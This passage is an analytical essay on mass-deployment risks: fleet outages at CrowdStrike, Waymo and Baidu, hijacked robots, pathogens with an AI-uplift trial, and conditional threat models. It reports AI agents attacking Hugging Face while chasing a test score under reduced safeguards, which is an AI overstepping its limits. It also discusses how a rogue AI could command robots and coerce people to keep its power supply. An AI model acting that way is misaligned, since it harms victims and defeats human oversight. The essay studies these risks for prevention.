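On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's largest companies at $5.4 billion.

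CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so it disabled an average of about 109,000 computers a minute, roughly twice the total number of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. The outage is very strong evidence that a single control point can reach millions of machines. CrowdStrike's own staff sent the update, so the outage isn't evidence that an outsider could have used that control point. It also exposed a weakness in relying on one channel for repairs, because computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

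Robotaxi companies have had much smaller failures of the same kind. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

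About 70 dispatchers assist Waymo's entire fleet at any one time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If 800 cars asked for help at once and each request took a minute, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes. Spread over a day, the same 800 requests would cause hardly any delay. Cars also lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout zone and stopped 1,593 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* says this count includes only stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at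 the substation. These delays are real cases of the harm that traffic models of Manhattan suggested, though San Francisco's roads did not split into disconnected networks.

Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, which studies internet law and policy, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

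On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lanes of fast elevated roads. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, puts the number at 80 to 100 and says that several other vehicles ran into the stopped cars. It says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and followed a rule to stop where they were, which is plausible but not an official finding.

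Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for driverless cars. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their own services were running normally. Having several companies therefore seems to have limited the failure to one fleet, although the suspension affected the whole industry. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had begun issuing permits again by late July.

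### Why a fault usually stops machines

A robot needs electricity, working sensors, sound software and often a network connection, and losing any one of these can stop it. Designers also make robots stop in response to many faults, because a stationary machine is usually less dangerous than one moving without reliable information. Very different faults can therefore bring a robot to a halt. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some Waymo cars in San Francisco blocked traffic because they had run out of charge.

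An attacker who wants machines to hurt people has a harder task, because the sensors, motors and navigation must keep working while the machine does something its maker never intended. Damaging too much of the software stops the robot, but damaging too little may leave it able to refuse the command or avoid the victim.

A shared fault can make machines do the wrong thing instead of stopping. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Any car with the same software might make that mistake, but only if it came to a flood. Accidents of this sort therefore tend to be scattered over time and place, whereas an attacker would try to create the dangerous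 situation everywhere at once.

An attacker who only wants to stop machines can do almost everything a fault can, and can also choose when. The San Francisco stoppage would have been more dangerous during an earthquake, when many more people would have needed ambulances. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for backup teams of remote operators in the same report.

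Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, however, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. China seems to be moving toward making driverless cars less dependent on a connection. According to iFeng, a draft national standard would require a driverless car to respond sensibly on its own when the connection is unstable or remote help fails.

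Such a rule would make accidents like the one in Wuhan less likely, but it could make hijacking harder to stop. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually "directed our fleet to pull over" during the blackout. A car that can continue without a connection might also keep following a hijacker's instructions after the company has cut it off. A car that loses its connection should probably be able to reach a harmless place and wait, as Vermeer and colleagues recommend, but not to finish its trip. Even then, somebody has to give the order to stop, and on the night of the blackout city officials struggled to reach Waymo until the mayor telephoned personally.

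Accidents reveal weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. After the blackout, Waymo promised to change its software and emergency procedures. Nobody has had similar practice for an attack in which the machines keep moving.

### Why pathogens are different

A drone can kill only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants ten times as many deaths needs roughly ten times as many drones. A contagious disease spreads from each victim to others. If every infected person infects two more, one case leads to about a million new infections in the twentieth round of spread (2²⁰). Starting with ten cases instead of one would produce a million new infections only three or four rounds sooner. The size of the first release therefore matters much less than how easily the disease spreads.

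Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, and a disease that spreads poorly never takes off. If each case infects an average of R others and R is below one, the expected total is:

total cases = first cases ÷ (1 − R)

At R = 0.5, 100 initial cases would lead to about 200 in total, compared with about 1,000 at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until something changes, so a small outbreak can become a worldwide disaster.

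Malicious software can spread in a similar way, but only among machines that already exist and share a weakness. The hacked Unitree humanoids could infect other robots nearby, but they could not build more. A swarm could multiply only if robots could run mines, factories and power stations without people, and today's humanoids are far from being able to do so.

A pathogen also can't be recalled or shut down centrally, even by the person who released it. Vaccines, treatment and isolation can slow its spread, but they take time and must reach many people. A fleet with a working stop command is much easier to control.

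The same property makes pathogens less attractive to most attackers, since a disease may spread back to the country that released it, as Choussat pointed out. Far more governments and armed groups therefore have a use for drones than for pathogens. The danger from pathogens comes more from the few people who would not care about the consequences, and from accidents. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that dangerous agents have leaked even from highly secure facilities.

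Robots are also easier for an amateur to misuse than pathogens. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) argues that any motivated individual or group could improvise a mobile weapon from commercial parts, while only a small number of well-resourced actors can produce biological or nuclear weapons. It adds that biology has strict rules on research and its preprint servers screen papers for dangerous material, whereas robotics has little of either. The paper is convincing about how easy it is to make one weapon, but it doesn't follow that the same amateur could make a hundred thousand, and an improvised robot can't reproduce and spread as a pathogen can.

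The worry is that AI could give novices the skills whose scarcity has kept biological weapons rare. A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), tested part of this worry. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. One group had help from AI language models, while the other had only the internet.

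About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the true effect could have been anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

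The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are much more capable, and it did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. That precaution was reasonable even though the trial later found no clear effect, because the companies had to decide before anyone knew the result.

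Evidence that AI helps novices hijack robots is less systematic. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant when he accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums, but we can't infer from one success how often other people would fail.

### A different attacker with the same machines

If a rogue AI replaced the human attacker, only one of the five premises would change much, the one about who takes command. The AI would still need large numbers of capable robots, a way to control them, and enough time to do harm before being stopped. It might write better software for a hijacked robot, but it couldn't overcome the limits of the robot's hardware, such as a vacuum cleaner's lack of hands. Defences such as separate control systems and reliable stop commands would therefore help against both a rogue AI and a hostile government.

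Some defences would work less well against a rogue AI than against human attackers. The threat of prison would not deter it, and it has no accomplices who might back out. It also might not need to break in, because large models running on company servers guide many robots, and a model with its own goals would already be giving the robots orders.

In one respect, a rogue AI would need more from its machines than a human attacker does. A terrorist can achieve his aim in an hour and have no further use for the robots. An AI trying to replace humanity would have to keep its computers supplied with electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. Until robots could do that work, it would depend on people it had persuaded, paid or threatened.

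Bales observes that traditional arguments about AI takeover assume an AI with a very strong drive for power and extreme capabilities. He thinks a takeover would require less of both if people had already handed much of society to AI systems, because the AI would have less left to seize. Mass deployment could therefore make a takeover easier even if no company or government misused its machines.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 make the line between misuse and accident harder to draw. Suppose three people each deploy a thousand agents. The first orders them to break into a company. The second tells them to get the highest score on a test, knows they might break in, and doesn't care. The third gives the same instruction as the second without suspecting any danger. All three groups of agents might carry out the same attack. The first case is misuse and the third is an accident,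 but the second is recklessness, which fits neither category well.

OpenAI falls between the second and third, because it had tried to isolate its agents but was testing them with reduced safeguards. Bales would count such an attack as an accident, because no human intended the harm. The International AI Safety Report likewise classifies loss of control as a kind of malfunction, separate from malicious use.

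Whether an AI attack was intended matters less to the victim than to everyone else. Hugging Face needed the same protection whatever OpenAI had intended. But intent affects how attacks can be prevented, since punishment may deter a criminal, while only better testing and containment will prevent a company from losing control by mistake. Deliberate and accidental attacks can also be hard to tell apart, so a government that ordered its AI agents to disable a rival's power grid could claim that they had acted on their own.

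### What each argument takes for granted

Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calls a threat model conditional if it is used to assess how likely catastrophe would be under certain assumptions about the future. In his own model, several harms from AI interact and weaken society until it suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This threshold is much higher than ten million deaths.

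He makes three main assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that power remains divided among many people and institutions, so no single actor can ignore the rest of the world. The second is that change is fast but slow enough for people to respond. The third is that AI agents become common, but none pursues an unlimited goal by any means available. He does not argue that these assumptions are true, and he allows that the crisis could later make them false.

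The table applies his approach to the arguments compared here.

| Argument | What it assumes | Does it fit Bales's starting assumptions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet accidents | Many machines share software or a service | Yes |
| Hijacked robots | Robots become skilled enough to do serious harm, and makers leave weaknesses | Yes |
| Purpose-built drones | Cheap drones can find people, and defences are weak | Yes |
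| Loyal machine forces | Machines replace the soldiers who might refuse | At first, but a successful coup could end the division of power |
| Engineered pathogens | Someone has both the skill and a reason to release one, or a laboratory makes a mistake | Yes |
| Rogue AI | An AI is able and inclined to escape control, and has the opportunity | The most extreme versions do not |

Accidents require the fewest assumptions because they are already happening, and rogue AI probably requires the most. The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is.

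It is easy to misread estimates from different conditional models. The chance of catastrophe is:

chance = chance that the assumptions hold × chance of catastrophe if they do

Suppose a robot insurgency had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a world with highly capable robots, but there was only a 5% chance of such a world arriving within the forecast period. The overall chance would be 0.5%. A pathogen with a 1% chance under existing conditions would be twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, even though its conditional probability is ten times lower. These numbers are illustrative, but readers of real forecasts could also make the mistake of comparing risks by their conditional probabilities alone.

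Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* compares several dangers under one set of assumptions, which avoids part of this problem. It ranks AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term threats, and autonomous drones as an intermediate one. The main reason is that AI can contribute to the first two mostly through software and knowledge, while drones also need hardware. This order is still plausible, although drone hardware is no longer scarce.

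Martin acknowledges that the scores rest on intuition. Martin's report also defines misuse more broadly, to include any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, such as a war that nobody wanted. It draws on a 2019 survey of AI researchers, whose median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7.

### What mass deployment adds

One difference between these dangers is how much they depend on large numbers of robots, drones and software agents. Engineered pathogens would be almost as dangerous without them, because disease spreads through people, and AI could still help someone make a pathogen. Robots might even be useful in a pandemic, for example by making deliveries, because they can't catch the disease.

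Without mass deployment, a rogue AI could still attack computer networks or manipulate people, but it would have fewer ways to act. Mass deployment increases the danger by letting an AI act physically and by making society depend on systems that it might control. Mass-deployed machines could also make nuclear war more likely, although that risk existed before them.

Shared software can cause enormous disruption without an attacker or any robots, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Robotaxis add a physical danger, because a car that stops when its software fails can block an ambulance. This physical harm has been limited so far, but it will probably grow as fleets do.

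Mass deployment adds the most risk where machines replace people whose cooperation an attacker would otherwise need, such as the fighters for a massacre or the soldiers for a coup. The machines could give one person an obedient force that can choose its victims, hold a building and stop when ordered. Neither a pathogen nor an ordinary software failure provides such a force.

These dangers could also make one another worse. Bales argues that repeated crises can exhaust the institutions that respond to them, citing Covid-19, which at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. A delivery fleet shutdown that might be a nuisance in an ordinary week could cut people off from food and medicine during a lockdown. A city that relies on such a fleet therefore needs some drivers and vehicles that do not depend on the fleet's control service.
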